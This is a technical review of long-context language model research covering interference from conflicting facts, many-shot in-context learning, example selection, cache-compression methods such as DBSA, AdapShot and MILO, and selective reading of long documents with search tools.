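Most of the loss came from sentences that gave a different code for the same river. Without any such sentences, accuracy across the five models was 97 to 100% at lengths of up to 2,048 tokens. With at least one, it fell to between 25 and 52%. The number of sentences about other things had almost no effect, explaining at most 0.3% of the variation in loss.

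However, if a text in this test gives the river two codes and doesn't say which is right, even a perfect reader can only guess. Splitting the probability evenly between two codes gives a loss of $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats (the unit of loss that Liu uses), and splitting it between three gives 1.10. At 2,048 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B lost 1.37 nats with one rival code and 2.24 with two, so even a perfect reader would have about half of that loss. At 32,000 tokens, the competing text contained about 50 rivals on average, so accuracy was low there partly because the question had no clear answer.

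Across Liu's 126,473 trials, the attention that remained on the correct sentence explained 35 to 58% of the variation in loss, depending on the model, while length explained only 2 to 8%. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the loss stayed near zero until the attention share fell to about 0.35, then rose steeply. This supports the view that rivals do harm by drawing attention away from the correct sentence. But Liu didn't change the attention directly, so the result is only a correlation. Within prompts without rivals, attention explained only 2 to 10% of the variation. The models were also small, so the numbers may not hold for models with million-token windows.

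### Is length harmful by itself?

An earlier experiment seemed to show that distance alone can lower performance. The researchers hid all the filler from attention but kept its position numbers, so the question and the evidence stayed far apart with no distracting text between them. Performance still dropped by at least 7.9% with 30,000 hidden tokens.

Liu repeated this with two models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and found drops of 11 to 18 points. In the river test, though, hiding the neutral text lowered the score by 46 points at 32,000 tokens, while leaving the same text visible did not lower it. Training never includes such large gaps between positions, so the gap itself may cause the drop. If so, the hidden-text experiment doesn't measure what happens in an ordinary long prompt.

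Length may still make reasoning harder. On MMLU, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 59.1% of questions correctly without filler, 57.5% with 4,096 tokens of visible neutral text, and 36.0% with the same amount of blank space. Liu reports no MMLU results with visible filler longer than 4,096 tokens.

### Few long texts in training

Another possible cause is lack of practice. DeepSeek's models, for example, train on million-token sequences only in the later stages of pretraining.

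Even those stages probably provide less long-range training than the sequence length suggests. DeepSeek packs documents from different sources into one sequence and uses a mask to prevent attention between them. A 65,700-token novel therefore trains the model only on distances of up to 65,700 tokens, even within a million-token sequence. Training on longer distances requires longer documents, which are much rarer.

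The decline of V4 beyond 128,000 tokens fits this explanation, and so does MiniMax-Text-01's low score despite its huge window. *LongBench Pro* also concludes that improving a model's effective context length raises scores far more than making the model several times larger. But the models in these comparisons differ in many other ways. In V4-Pro, sparse attention could also contribute to the decline, because each selection covers 1,024 merged entries, about 3% of those in a prompt of 128,000 tokens but only 0.4% at a million. To isolate the effect of training, developers would have to train otherwise identical models on different amounts of long text.

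### Whole documents as examples

A few-shot prompt with whole documents combines several of these difficulties. The examples are long, resemble the test document, and contain many details that would be plausible but wrong in a summary of the test document. The model has to imitate the example summaries while ignoring almost all of their content. If the question is who will prepare the next budget, each of the five example transcripts may contain a name that is correct only for its own meeting.

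None of the tests above directly measures how much this lowers accuracy, so the effect can only be inferred. MRCR comes closest, because the model has to pick out one of several similar texts. Going by V4-Pro's scores, the meeting prompt is within the range where retrieval is stable, while the book prompt, at 394,000 tokens, is in the range where retrieval declines.

The two prompts probably also lead to different kinds of error. Meetings of the same team share names, projects and recurring agenda items, so they contain many rivals. Six unrelated novels have different characters and settings, so a question that names a character has few rivals in the other five books. Liu's results suggest that such text does little harm, at least in short prompts. The bigger problem is therefore likely to be length for the books and rivals for the meetings.

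Some features of a few-shot prompt should help the model use a long input. The test document normally comes last, close to the question, which was a good position even for early models. Headings can also show which document the question refers to, a clue that was missing from the river test. Given DeepSeek's results, an evaluator who turns off reasoning to save tokens may underestimate how useful long examples are.

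DeepSeek uses one example when it tests base models on LongBench v2. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, it reports 51.5% for V4-Pro, 44.7% for V4-Flash and 45.2% for V4.1-Flash, so V4.1-Flash scored no lower than V4-Flash despite its much smaller cache. DeepSeek lists no zero-shot scores, so the results don't show whether the example helped.

A direct test would compare three prompts for each test transcript: one without examples, one with five solved examples, and one with the same amount of unrelated text in place of the examples. The difference between the prompt without examples and the one with unrelated text would show how much the added length alone hurts performance. Counting how often names and decisions from the example meetings appear in the answers would show how much the examples interfere.

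## Do more examples still improve results?

Results for labeling short texts can keep improving up to hundreds or even thousands of examples. The gains for summaries and reasoning are smaller and less regular, and extra examples sometimes lower the score. Most of this research uses short examples, so it applies only indirectly to prompts with whole transcripts or books.

### From ten examples to a thousand

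Two studies from 2024 are the usual starting point. In *Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, Agarwal and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro generally did better with far more examples than the typical handful, both at classification and at tasks that require longer answers. Bertsch and colleagues used open models, mostly versions of Llama-2 with 7 billion weights, so they could also change how the models attend to the examples.

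Increasing the number of examples from 10 to 1,000 raised the accuracy of a Llama-2 model adapted to 80,000 tokens by an average of 36.8 points over five classification datasets. Much of this gain probably comes from the examples covering more of the labels. Clinic-150, one of the datasets, has 151 labels, and ten examples can show at most ten of them. The researchers let the model output only valid labels, so the gain doesn't come from getting the format right.

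Selecting examples carefully mattered less as their number grew. On Banking-77, a set of customer questions to a bank, choosing the examples most similar to the test question beat random choice by 51.5 points with one example but by only 4.9 with 1,500. Using a fixed random set therefore loses little at that scale, and it lets the software reuse its cache for every question.

The order of the examples also mattered less with more examples. Shuffling 1,000 examples changed less than half as many answers as shuffling 10. But grouping the examples by label lowered the score on Clinic-150 by 25.7 points with 1,169 examples.

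On SAMSum, the dataset of chat summaries, scores rose slightly up to at least 250 examples. The original Llama-2, whose window holds about 24 of these longer examples, reached 79.8 on BERTScore, a measure of how close a summary is in meaning to the reference. The 80,000-token version reached 81.2, though its extra training may account for part of the difference. Choosing similar examples hardly helped and was sometimes worse than choosing at random.

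### Looking up similar examples

Extra examples could help in two ways. The model might combine them into a general rule for telling the labels apart, or it might look up the few that resemble the test question and copy their labels. To test this, Bertsch and colleagues divided the examples into blocks and let each example attend only to its own block, the two before it and the first block in the prompt. The test question could still attend to everything.

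On Banking-77, letting examples attend only to others in the same block of 50 was enough to keep 95% of the accuracy of full attention. Some prompting systems use such blocks to save computation. Adding more blocks of the same size still raised accuracy a lot, so the number of examples the test question could attend to mattered more than the connections between them. This supports the lookup explanation, because a model that works out a general rule from the examples should do worse when distant examples can't attend to each other. The examples do need some contact with each other, since accuracy was close to zero with blocks of fewer than 10.

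Lookup works well when the prompt contains a similar question with the right label. It is much less useful for summarising a meeting, because the model can't reuse another meeting's summary. Lookup is the best-supported explanation for the large gains, and it gives little reason to expect similar gains from five, or even fifty, example transcripts.

### Tasks where more examples help less

*LongICLBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested 15 models on six classification tasks with 28 to 174 labels, using one to five examples per label. On Banking-77, most models improved with more examples, but gained little after the third per label. On harder tasks, such as naming the relationship between two characters in a TV dialogue, only GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o kept improving. The other models peaked at about 13,000 to 25,000 tokens. Some models also favoured labels that appeared late in the prompt.

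The hardest task, Discovery, asks which of 174 linking words or phrases belongs between two sentences. Gemini 1.5 Pro got 14% right and the other prompted models scored close to zero, while BERT, a much smaller and older model, reached 87% after fine-tuning. Bertsch and colleagues object that models score near zero on Discovery with any number of examples, even very few. The result therefore shows that the task is hard for prompted models, but it doesn't show that long prompts cause the failure.

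Zou, Khalifa and Wang (2024), in *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation*, tried to separate tasks that a model can solve by finding similar examples from tasks where it has to learn from all of them. For each prompt length, they removed either the 10% of examples most similar to the test question or the 10% least similar. They then averaged the ratio of the two scores over seven lengths $l$ from 1,000 to 64,000 tokens:

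$$\text{SLR}=\frac{1}{7}\sum_{l}\frac{\text{score}_l\ \text{without the least similar examples}}{\text{score}_l\ \text{without the most similar examples}}$$

If a model scores 80 without the least similar examples and 64 without the most similar ones, the ratio is 1.25, which suggests that it relies on the similar ones. Classification tasks had high ratios. Mathematics, summarisation and most reasoning tasks were close to 1. Zou and colleagues built a benchmark, ManyICLBench, from both groups. These are some of the average scores:

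| Model | Tasks | 1,000 tokens | 16,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | similar examples suffice | 38.8 | 73.1 | 78.5 | 65.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | all examples needed | 53.3 | 56.4 | 54.4 | 18.6 |
| Qwen2-72B | similar examples suffice | 36.4 | 73.4 | 77.5 | 77.5 |
| Qwen2-72B | all examples needed | 48.0 | 51.0 | 48.0 | 48.2 |
| Mistral-Nemo, 12B | similar examples suffice | 33.4 | 65.4 | 63.6 | 61.7 |
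| Mistral-Nemo, 12B | all examples needed | 38.3 | 33.1 | 30.5 | 27.1 |

Zou and colleagues report that many models' scores on tasks of the second kind dropped significantly at only 16,000 tokens. Mistral-Nemo is a clear example. The two larger models' scores held up at longer lengths, but gained only about 3 points as prompts grew from 1,000 to 16,000 tokens.

It is doubtful whether these tasks need all the examples. We would also see a ratio close to 1 if the examples made no difference. For some of the tasks, new examples helped little more than repeats of old ones, which fits that explanation.

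Summarisation was in between. Its examples, news articles with summaries, averaged 621 tokens. Most models improved as examples were added, but by less and less. With prompts of 128,000 tokens, which hold up to 220 examples, Llama-3.1-70B no longer kept to the single sentence requested and added details that weren't in the reference summaries. So a very long prompt can make a model worse even at following the format, which is usually the easiest thing to learn from examples.

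### Choosing among long examples

In *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models*, Baek, Lee and colleagues (2024) provide some of the closest evidence on long-document prompts. Their 18 datasets include summaries of scientific papers and government reports. They tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama-3.1-70B, and compared random examples with similar examples, varied examples, examples sorted from easy to hard, and only hard examples.

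The alternatives to choosing examples at random were significantly better in only 18 of 216 comparisons, and in none of the 36 on summarisation. Sorting the examples by similarity to the test item, in either direction, made no measurable difference. Similar examples did help when the prompt contained only a few, as a prompt with five transcripts does, but the SAMSum results suggest that this benefit may not extend to summaries.

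Summarisation scores rose at first and then fell as examples were added. Across all tasks, the decline generally began when the prompt took up more than a quarter of the context window. A quarter of Gemini 1.5 Pro's 2-million-token window is 500,000 tokens, more than the book prompt, but a quarter of Llama's 128,000-token window holds only about two transcripts. The researchers repeated examples when they ran out of new ones, so part of the decline is due to length rather than additional examples. The threshold may also differ for newer models.

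### Worked solutions as examples

An example can also include the reasoning that leads to its answer, called a chain of thought. Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested up to 128 such examples in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML. A worked geometry problem is about 30 times as long as a Banking-77 example.

Models without a reasoning mode didn't improve reliably. On geometry, Qwen2.5-14B averaged 58.4% with 16 examples and 57.4% with 90. Llama-3.1-8B improved from 23.6% to 32.8%, but its results depended on the order of the examples, with a standard deviation of up to 8 points across random orders. Even the larger Llama-3.3-70B sometimes lost accuracy with more examples, so the small size of the other models doesn't explain the problem.

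Models with a reasoning mode did better, though not on every task:

| Model and test | 16 examples | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, geometry | 66.2 | 65.8 | 65.1 | 73.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, number theory | 86.7 | 88.0 | 86.3 | 90.9 |
| Qwen3-14B, detective stories | 76.0 | 74.0 | 70.8 | 72.7 |
| GPT-5.2, geometry | 76.0 | 74.7 | 75.4 | 75.8 |
| GPT-5.2, number theory | 89.6 | 91.1 | 88.6 | 91.5 |
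| GPT-5.2, detective stories | 80.5 | 82.5 | 83.8 | 85.7 |

Qwen3-14B's gain of almost 7 points on geometry came entirely from the last doubling of the number of examples. With 128 examples, it also wrote 24% fewer reasoning tokens than with 16. Turning off its reasoning mode lowered the score at 128 examples to 65.8%. Chung and colleagues conclude that a model has to reason about the examples to benefit from them. But turning off reasoning would probably lower accuracy with any number of examples, and they report this comparison only for 128.

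GPT-5.2 gained nothing on geometry but improved steadily on the detective stories. That test requires understanding long narratives, so it is closer to the book prompt than the mathematics is. But the examples can't have contained whole novels, because the prompts for the Qwen models were limited to 131,000 tokens, which leaves about 1,000 for each of 128 examples.

Chung and colleagues also tested whether models learn methods from the worked solutions. They kept every question and final answer but replaced every solution with the one from the first example. With 128 examples, this lowered Qwen3-14B's geometry score from 73.1% to 70.6% and Qwen3-8B's from 67.0% to 65.8%. They see this as evidence that the models follow the procedures in the examples, but the effect is small. Qwen3-8B had scored 57.6% with 16 examples, so it kept about 87% of its gain from the additional examples even though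 nearly all the solutions belonged to a different problem.

Worked solutions to similar questions gave worse results than unselected or dissimilar ones, because problems that look alike can need different methods. In one case, the test problem and the similar example were both about right-angled triangles, but the test problem needed Pythagoras' theorem, while the example's solution used the fixed side ratio of a triangle with a 60-degree angle.

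The effect of order was also the opposite of what researchers had found for labelling tasks, since it grew with the number of examples. Chung and colleagues suspected that abrupt changes of topic were to blame. They represented each example as a vector $e_i$, so that a sequence of examples traces a path, and measured how sharply the path turns at each one:

$$\theta_i=\arccos\frac{(e_i-e_{i-1})\cdot(e_{i+1}-e_i)}{\lVert e_i-e_{i-1}\rVert\,\lVert e_{i+1}-e_i\rVert}$$

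An angle of 0 degrees means the path goes straight on, and 180 degrees means it doubles back. Orders with smaller angles tended to give higher accuracy, with a correlation of −0.55. Reordering 64 geometry examples to reduce the turns raised GPT-5.2's score from 75.4% to 80.8%. With vectors from a different embedding model, the same method reached only 76.8%, and with 128 examples it made almost no difference. Trying several orders is therefore worthwhile, but this method won't always find a good one.

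Models also learned more from solutions they had written themselves than from the ones in the dataset. With 16 of its own solutions, all with wrong final answers, Llama-3.1-8B scored 35.6% on geometry, 12 points more than with correct solutions from the dataset. This advantage was smaller for stronger models.

### Examples that lower accuracy

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers*, reported a case where examples did great harm. They gave Ministral-3-8B, a small model from Mistral, competition mathematics problems with different sets of worked examples:

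| Prompt | Average length in tokens | Correct | Answer matches an example's |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | – | 87.5% | – |
| Three random examples | 3,859 | 68.1% | 15.1% |
| One similar example | 3,807 | 68.5% | 14.9% |
| Three similar examples | 11,112 | 26.5% | 64.3% |

In most of its responses to the longest prompt, the model gave the answer to one of the example problems. This kind of interference could make a model report decisions from the wrong meeting, and it happened in a prompt shorter than an average transcript. The similar examples came from problems that the model sometimes failed to solve, so their solutions were longer. With only one similar example, accuracy returned to what it was with three random examples, which suggests that length caused much of the drop in accuracy.

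A larger or newer model would probably confuse the problems less often, but not every small model had this trouble. A Gemma 4 model of similar size scored 67.7% without examples, 77.9% with three random examples and 74.1% with three similar ones.

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave a model a reworded version of the test problem with its solution, which is close to an ideal example. Accuracy rose well above the level without examples. Repeating the example helped slightly more at first, but as the copies accumulated, accuracy fell below the level without examples. Every copy contained the right method, so the added length alone caused the drop.

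### Current models and the answer format

Examples can raise a score just by showing the model how to write its answer. Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, measured this effect on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They marked the answers of Qwen2.5-7B in two ways. One was to search for a number after the marker that the dataset uses, and the other was to ask the model to state its final answer as a number:

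| Worked examples | Correct, searching for the marker | Correct, asking for the number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 86.9% |
| 4 | 52.8% | 87.6% |
| 8 | 72.9% | 86.4% |
| 16 | 81.1% | 84.5% |

The last column shows that the model could already solve the problems, since it scored 88.6% there without any examples. The examples only taught it where to put the answer, although the middle column makes it look as if they taught it mathematics. Worked examples did raise Llama-3.1-8B's score by about 13 points, but adding the phrase "Let's think step by step" helped slightly more.

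Gemma 4's gain from examples probably has a similar cause. Zhang and colleagues found that the model often failed to put its answer in the required box. When a second model extracted the answers, Gemma 4's score without examples rose from 67.7% to about 91%. They didn't repeat this test with examples, but most of the 10-point gain could well have come from the model boxing its answers more often.

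Examples may also add less to models already trained extensively to follow instructions. In *FewMMBench* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine text with other media, such models gained little from four or eight examples, while models without this training sometimes gained more than ten points. Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht (2026), in *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, on six short tasks. It averaged 74.5% without examples, 77.8% with 200 and 76.9% with 300. It did about as well, at 78.3%, with five similar examples retrieved for each question from a pool of 300.

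There is less evidence on the strongest models of 2026, but some of it shows that examples help with more than format. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026), the prompt contains a sequence of fruit names from a random walk around a hidden map. The model has to work out the map and name the fruit two steps to the right of a given one. The instructions list the allowed answers and ask for exactly one, so the format is clear without examples.

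GPT-6.1-Terra scored much higher with examples, exceeding 80% with 32. Its scores were clearly lower when the researchers shuffled the sequence in the test question, so the model must have used the map and not just ruled out unlikely answers. In an earlier study of a related task, *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026), open models did poorly even with solved examples.

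The researchers turned GPT-6.1-Terra's reasoning off and limited answers to 16 tokens. A model that can reason first might work out the task from the instructions alone and need the examples less. GPT-5.2's results on the detective stories suggest that examples can still help a reasoning model on some tasks. But the items in both tests are short, so it is still an open question whether a current frontier model would write better meeting summaries after reading five example transcripts.

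## What can be done when full examples or inputs do not fit?

When a prompt with full examples is too long, the least drastic methods cut text from the examples and leave the test document whole. Others keep every example but store it less exactly, or load only parts of the test document. Fine-tuning removes the examples from the prompt.

### Examples cut to their relevant passages

*Unifying Conformal Language Tasks with In-Context Ensembles* tests how well models find the sentences in a document that matter for a task, such as the evidence in a clinical trial report. Each example is a document with its relevant sentences marked. When documents are long, the method shortens the examples as follows:

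1. Keep every relevant sentence.
2. Keep one or two sentences before each of them and one or two after, choosing the numbers at random.
3. Add a random sample of the remaining sentences, as many as step 2 kept.

The random numbers in step 2 presumably stop the model from learning that the relevant sentence is always in the middle. The sample in step 3 shows what irrelevant text elsewhere in the document looks like.

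In SubSumE, a dataset where the task is to select sentences from Wikipedia articles for a query, the average document has 461 sentences, and about 2.5% of them are relevant. A shortened example would therefore have about 12 relevant sentences, 35 neighbours and 35 others, which is less than a fifth of its original length. If the examples in the meeting and book prompts shrank at the same rate, the meeting prompt would go from 86,500 tokens to about 27,000, and the book prompt from 394,000 to about 123,000, just short enough for a 128,000-token window.

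The paper compared full and shortened examples on SubSumE, using Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite. The score is mean average precision, which rises as the model ranks relevant sentences closer to the top. If a document has two relevant sentences and the model ranks them first and fourth, the document's score is the average of 1/1 and 2/4, or 0.75.

| | 2 examples | 3 examples | 5 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
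| Full examples | 0.206 | 0.174 | 0.112 |
| Shortened examples | 0.309 | 0.294 | 0.267 |

Shortening helped in every column, but adding examples lowered the score in both rows. A hand-written instruction without examples scored 0.289, so full examples did worse than none, and two shortened ones did only slightly better. The paper reports 0.340 elsewhere for what looks like the same setup with two shortened examples, so the size of that gain is uncertain. The ablation covers only one dataset and one model.

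The extra text in the full examples is more likely to have distracted the model than to have overflowed its context window. The paper suggests overflow, but six documents of this length come to well under 100,000 tokens, and the model accepts about a million.

Meeting summaries don't come with the relevant transcript sentences marked, but software can identify them approximately. For a dataset of company earnings calls, the paper marked the transcript sentences that best matched the wording of a human-written summary, and the same method could work for meetings. One drawback is that shortened examples overstate the share of relevant sentences. That share is about 15% in a shortened SubSumE example, so a model might learn to select too much.

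The same paper also spreads examples over several prompts. It chooses two examples in each of four ways, runs the model once with each pair, and averages the four scores for every sentence. On SubSumE this scored 0.464, while eight examples in a single prompt scored at most 0.369. Part of the gain comes from averaging, since four averaged runs without examples scored 0.370 and a single run without examples scored 0.289.

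With transcripts of 14,400 tokens, eight examples and the test input make a prompt of about 130,000 tokens. Splitting the examples into four pairs, each in its own prompt with the test transcript, reduces the longest prompt to 43,200 tokens. It also cuts the attention computation by more than half, although the model reads the test transcript four times. If the outputs are scores, they are easy to average, but a summarisation task would need a further step to merge the four summaries.

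### Examples made from the test document

DoubleDipper, a method by Cattan and colleagues, uses no example documents. It picks three random paragraphs from the test document and has a small model write a question and answer about each. The prompt contains the document, the three questions with their answers, and finally the real question. Each example gives the number of the paragraph that contains the answer, so the model being prompted learns to identify the relevant paragraph before it answers.

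The examples add very few tokens because they all refer to the same document. The researchers also checked 150 of these questions and answers, written by Gemma 2 2B, a model with about 2 billion weights, and found 93.5% of them correct.

Across eight models and seven tasks, the average score rose by 16 points. Asking the model to name its evidence, without any examples, accounted for 9.7 of these, and the examples added 6.3. The effect varied greatly between tasks, as these averages over the eight models show:

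| Task | Metric | Question only | Asked for evidence | Evidence and three examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (facts from several passages) | word overlap | 20.0 | 44.2 | 53.2 |
| People in Rooms (true or false) | correct answers | 72.1 | 78.0 | 91.4 |
| Lost in the Middle (one fact among 20 passages) | correct answers | 61.7 | 62.9 | 61.5 |

The starting score on HotpotQA was probably low because the answers were long, which the word-overlap metric penalises, so some of that gain likely came from a change in format. The gain on the true-or-false task is harder to explain that way. On Lost in the Middle, the examples didn't help on average, though for some models they made accuracy less dependent on where the fact was.

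One example already gave most of the benefit. Going from one to three added about 2 points, and going to ten added very little.

The documents in these tests had only about 1,000 to 4,000 tokens. Three questions would still add almost nothing to a prompt containing a whole book, but these results don't show whether they would help. The method also suits question answering better than summarization, because a question about one paragraph of a transcript doesn't show how long a summary should be or which decisions belong in it.

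### Choosing from precomputed examples

Prefix caching works only if every prompt begins with the same examples. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Many-Shot In-Context Learning with Dynamic Block-Sparse Attention*, make it possible to store the cache and still choose different examples for each question. Their method, DBSA, works like this:

1. Divide the examples at random into blocks of 50.
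2. Compute the keys and values of each block once, with the limited attention that Bertsch and colleagues tested: each block attends only to itself, the two before it and the first.
3. For each test question, use BM25, a standard keyword-matching method, to find the most similar blocks, up to 30% of the total.
4. Join the caches of these blocks and the first block, give the tokens new positions, and let the question attend to all of them.

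The limited attention in step 2 means that adding new examples takes little computation, and the whole collection can be larger than the model's context window. The connections between blocks are essential, though. With Llama-2-7B and the question attending to every block, average accuracy was 0.84 with full attention and 0.82 with the pattern above. It fell to 0.27 when blocks could not attend to the two preceding blocks, and to 0.09 when each block attended only to itself.

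Xiao and colleagues tested DBSA on five sets of short texts to label. These are the averages for Llama-3.1-8B with 90,000 tokens of examples, with times relative to the first row:

| Method | Accuracy | Setup time | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose examples for each question, no cache | 0.91 | 1 | 1 |
| Same examples for every question, cached | 0.91 | 6.5 | 0.06 |
| DBSA | 0.90 | 4 | 0.053 |
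| Fine-tuning | 0.83 | more than 1,500 | 0.046 |

On this model, DBSA was only about 12% faster per question than an ordinary cached prompt. On Llama-2-7B, whose heads don't share keys and values, it was more than twice as fast. DBSA doesn't reduce the size of the stored cache, which takes 11.1 GB for 90,000 tokens in Llama-3.1-8B.

*AdapShot* also varies the number of examples. It computes the cache of each example separately and ranks the examples by how strongly the test question attends to them. It then tries different numbers of examples and, for each, asks the model whether it is confident enough to answer. From the probabilities of "yes" and "no", the software calculates the entropy, a measure of indecision:

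$$H=-p_{\text{yes}}\ln p_{\text{yes}}-p_{\text{no}}\ln p_{\text{no}}$$

An even split between the two probabilities gives an entropy of 0.693. The software uses the smallest number of examples that brings the entropy below a threshold. In one case the threshold was 0.65, or a split of about 65 to 35. The entropy was between 0.667 and 0.704 with 4 to 16 examples and fell to 0.623 with 28. (Values above 0.693 are possible only if the two probabilities don't add up to 1.) These differences are small. By this formula, the search would also stop if the model assigned a high probability to *not* being able to answer.

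The separately computed examples all start at position 0. To join them, the software rotates each key by the angle for its new position, which takes much less computation than recomputing the key. Without this correction, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 64.9% to 45.6%.

Qwen2.5-7B did better with the correction than with DBSA on all seven tasks and ran 4.64 times as fast on average. But DBSA was slower in these tests than a plain prompt with 256 examples, so it may not have run well on the Huawei processors used. Most of AdapShot's own speed seems to come from using fewer examples, because reusing the cache cut running time by only 2.5 to 10.7% on the three tasks where the researchers measured it.

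The accuracy figures should also be read with caution. The same model scored 88.6% on GSM8K without examples in Pushkin and colleagues' tests, so AdapShot's 64.9% partly measures how often the answer had the expected form.

It is also unclear why AdapShot works with examples that never attended to each other, when isolated blocks failed badly in Xiao and colleagues' tests. The models and tasks differ, and the choice of examples may also matter.

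### A smaller cache for the same examples

Of these three cache methods, only *MILO* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) makes the stored cache smaller. It relies on the similarity between examples. If many tokens have similar keys, a few basic vectors, mixed in different proportions, can approximate all those keys.

For one head, the keys of a block form a table with $B$ rows, one per token, and $d$ columns. MILO replaces the table with the product of two narrower ones, which reduces the number of stored values from $Bd$ to about

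$$r(B+d)$$

where $r$, the rank, is the number of basic vectors. For a block of 2,000 tokens and keys of length 128, a rank of 60 reduces 256,000 numbers to about 128,000. The software compresses the values in the same way, and before each answer it rebuilds approximate keys and values for the blocks it has selected.

Some blocks are more repetitive than others, so MILO gives them different ranks. It starts every block at a minimum rank, then adds basis vectors one at a time, each to the block that gains the most information from it, until the memory budget runs out. Zhao and colleagues also found that keys are easier to compress than values, and that the cache becomes more repetitive as the number of examples grows.

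With 512 examples and half the memory, average accuracy over six tasks fell from 75.3% to 72.5% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 67.7% to 64.7% for Qwen2.5-3B. The loss was larger on some tasks. On SVAMP, a set of short arithmetic problems, the 7B model's accuracy fell from 68.4% to 63.2%.

Storing numbers in 8 bits also halves the cache, and seems to reduce accuracy less than MILO does. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, MILO lowered the 7B model's accuracy by 2.8 points, and adding 8-bit storage lowered it by another 1.3. MILO is therefore more useful as an addition to quantisation than as a replacement for it. Combining MILO with KIVI, the 2-bit method described earlier, made the cache 5.3 times smaller, with an accuracy of 70.1%.

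The paper's abstract gives a speedup of up to 1.8 times, while its experiments section reports an average of 1.6 and a maximum of 3.2. These figures are for a 24 GB card with the cache in main memory, so most of the benefit comes from moving less data to the GPU. If the full cache already fits in GPU memory, rebuilding the keys and values might slow the model down.

### Would these methods work for transcripts?

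None of the three papers used long documents as examples. The examples in Xiao and colleagues' tests averaged about 26 to 38 tokens each. Zhao and colleagues used four datasets of the same kind and two sets of mathematics problems. AdapShot's tasks also have short items, of which the longest are probably reading-comprehension questions about a single passage.

DBSA would save less with a few long examples. If each of five transcripts formed one block, its attention pattern would skip only one connection, between the fifth transcript and the second. Smaller blocks would save more, but a block of 1,500 tokens holds only about a tenth of a transcript, so BM25 might select part of a meeting without its summary.

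Computing each transcript's cache separately, as AdapShot does, looks more promising. Processing five transcripts separately takes a fifth of the attention work of processing them in a row, and software could combine any of the caches later. MILO's compression would shrink the examples' cache for the meeting prompt from 9.4 GB to 4.7 GB in Llama-3.1-8B. But transcripts of different meetings may have less in common than hundreds of short questions, so the loss of accuracy could be greater.

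### Reading only parts of the input

When the test document alone is too long, changing the examples doesn't help. Belcak and colleagues save the document as a file and give the model tools to search it. The model can look for a word or phrase, get the matching lines, and open a passage of up to 8,000 characters around them. It repeats this until it can answer.

One task in LongBench v2 is to translate a sentence from Kalamang, a language with very few speakers, using a grammar of about a million characters. In a recorded run, the model searched the 19,000 lines of text for a word from the sentence, then read 36 lines around one of the matches.

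If the conversation grows too long, the software uses compaction. The model writes a short recap of what it has found and what it still has to do, then continues in a new conversation that contains only the task and the recap. Belcak and colleagues found that recaps work better as a brief for the remaining work than as a balanced summary. Such a brief includes the task nearly word for word, the current plan and the facts needed next.

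In the strictest setting, compaction began at 12,000 tokens and no conversation could exceed 16,000. The table compares this setting with giving the model the full input. For the needle test, the limit was 48,000 tokens.

| Benchmark | Claude Opus 4.5, full input | Selective | GPT 5.6 Sol, full input | Selective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongBench v2 (multiple choice) | 68.0 | 67.6 | 70.8 | 72.6 |
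| LOONG (reports, court cases, papers) | 70.1 | 79.3 | 79.3 | 82.7 |
| AA-LCR (sets of real documents) | 65.0 | 84.0 | 82.0 | 83.0 |
| Needle in a haystack | 60.0 | 100.0 | 80.0 | 100.0 |
| RULER (retrieval and tracking) | 62.5 | 95.7 | 65.5 | 96.4 |
| Counting-Stars (find 32 marked numbers) | 65.1 | 81.2 | 76.6 | 81.2 |
| BABILong (facts hidden in books) | 67.1 | 92.0 | 70.7 | 94.0 |

Across all settings tested, selective reading changed the results by −0.4 to +40.0 points for Opus 4.5 and by +1.0 to +30.9 points for GPT 5.6 Sol. Belcak and colleagues conclude that long-input tasks don't need long contexts.

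### How fair is the comparison?

Besides the advantage of a shorter context, the selective reader had search tools, could work in several steps and wrote far more text. Going by the published token counts for LOONG, Opus 4.5 wrote about 190 output tokens per question with the full input, and GPT 5.6 Sol wrote about 60. With selective reading, both wrote roughly 3,000 to 9,000. The baseline on this test therefore had almost no tokens to reason with, and DeepSeek's results showed that reasoning alone can raise long-context scores considerably.

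LongBench v2 seems to be the fairest of the seven comparisons because, judging by the token counts, the baseline probably also took several steps, and Opus 4.5 wrote about as much in both conditions. It is also the test where the scores hardly changed. This result supports the claim that selective reading can match a full reading on such questions, but not that it is generally better.

RULER's texts, which all had 256,000 or 500,000 tokens, were also too long for Opus 4.5's window of 200,000, so that model's baseline can't have read any of them whole. They do fit in GPT 5.6 Sol's window, so length limits don't explain its low baseline score.

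The largest gains were on artificial tests that suit a search tool. In Counting-Stars, for example, the target numbers are marked, so a search for the right pattern can find them all. Belcak and colleagues attribute the perfect needle scores to words that the question and the hidden sentence share, or to common synonyms. Such results are weak evidence of how well the model would understand a contract or a novel.

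All seven benchmarks also ask for answers that depend on limited parts of the text. Other tasks need nearly all of it:

- summarising a meeting or a book
- estimating what share of a set of reviews is positive
- checking that a contract nowhere mentions a certain obligation
- finding contradictions in a long story

A model with file tools could still read everything in order. An average book would take roughly 35 passages of the maximum size and several recaps, and each recap could lose something that matters later. The seven tests hardly measure this risk because the model usually needed at most one recap.

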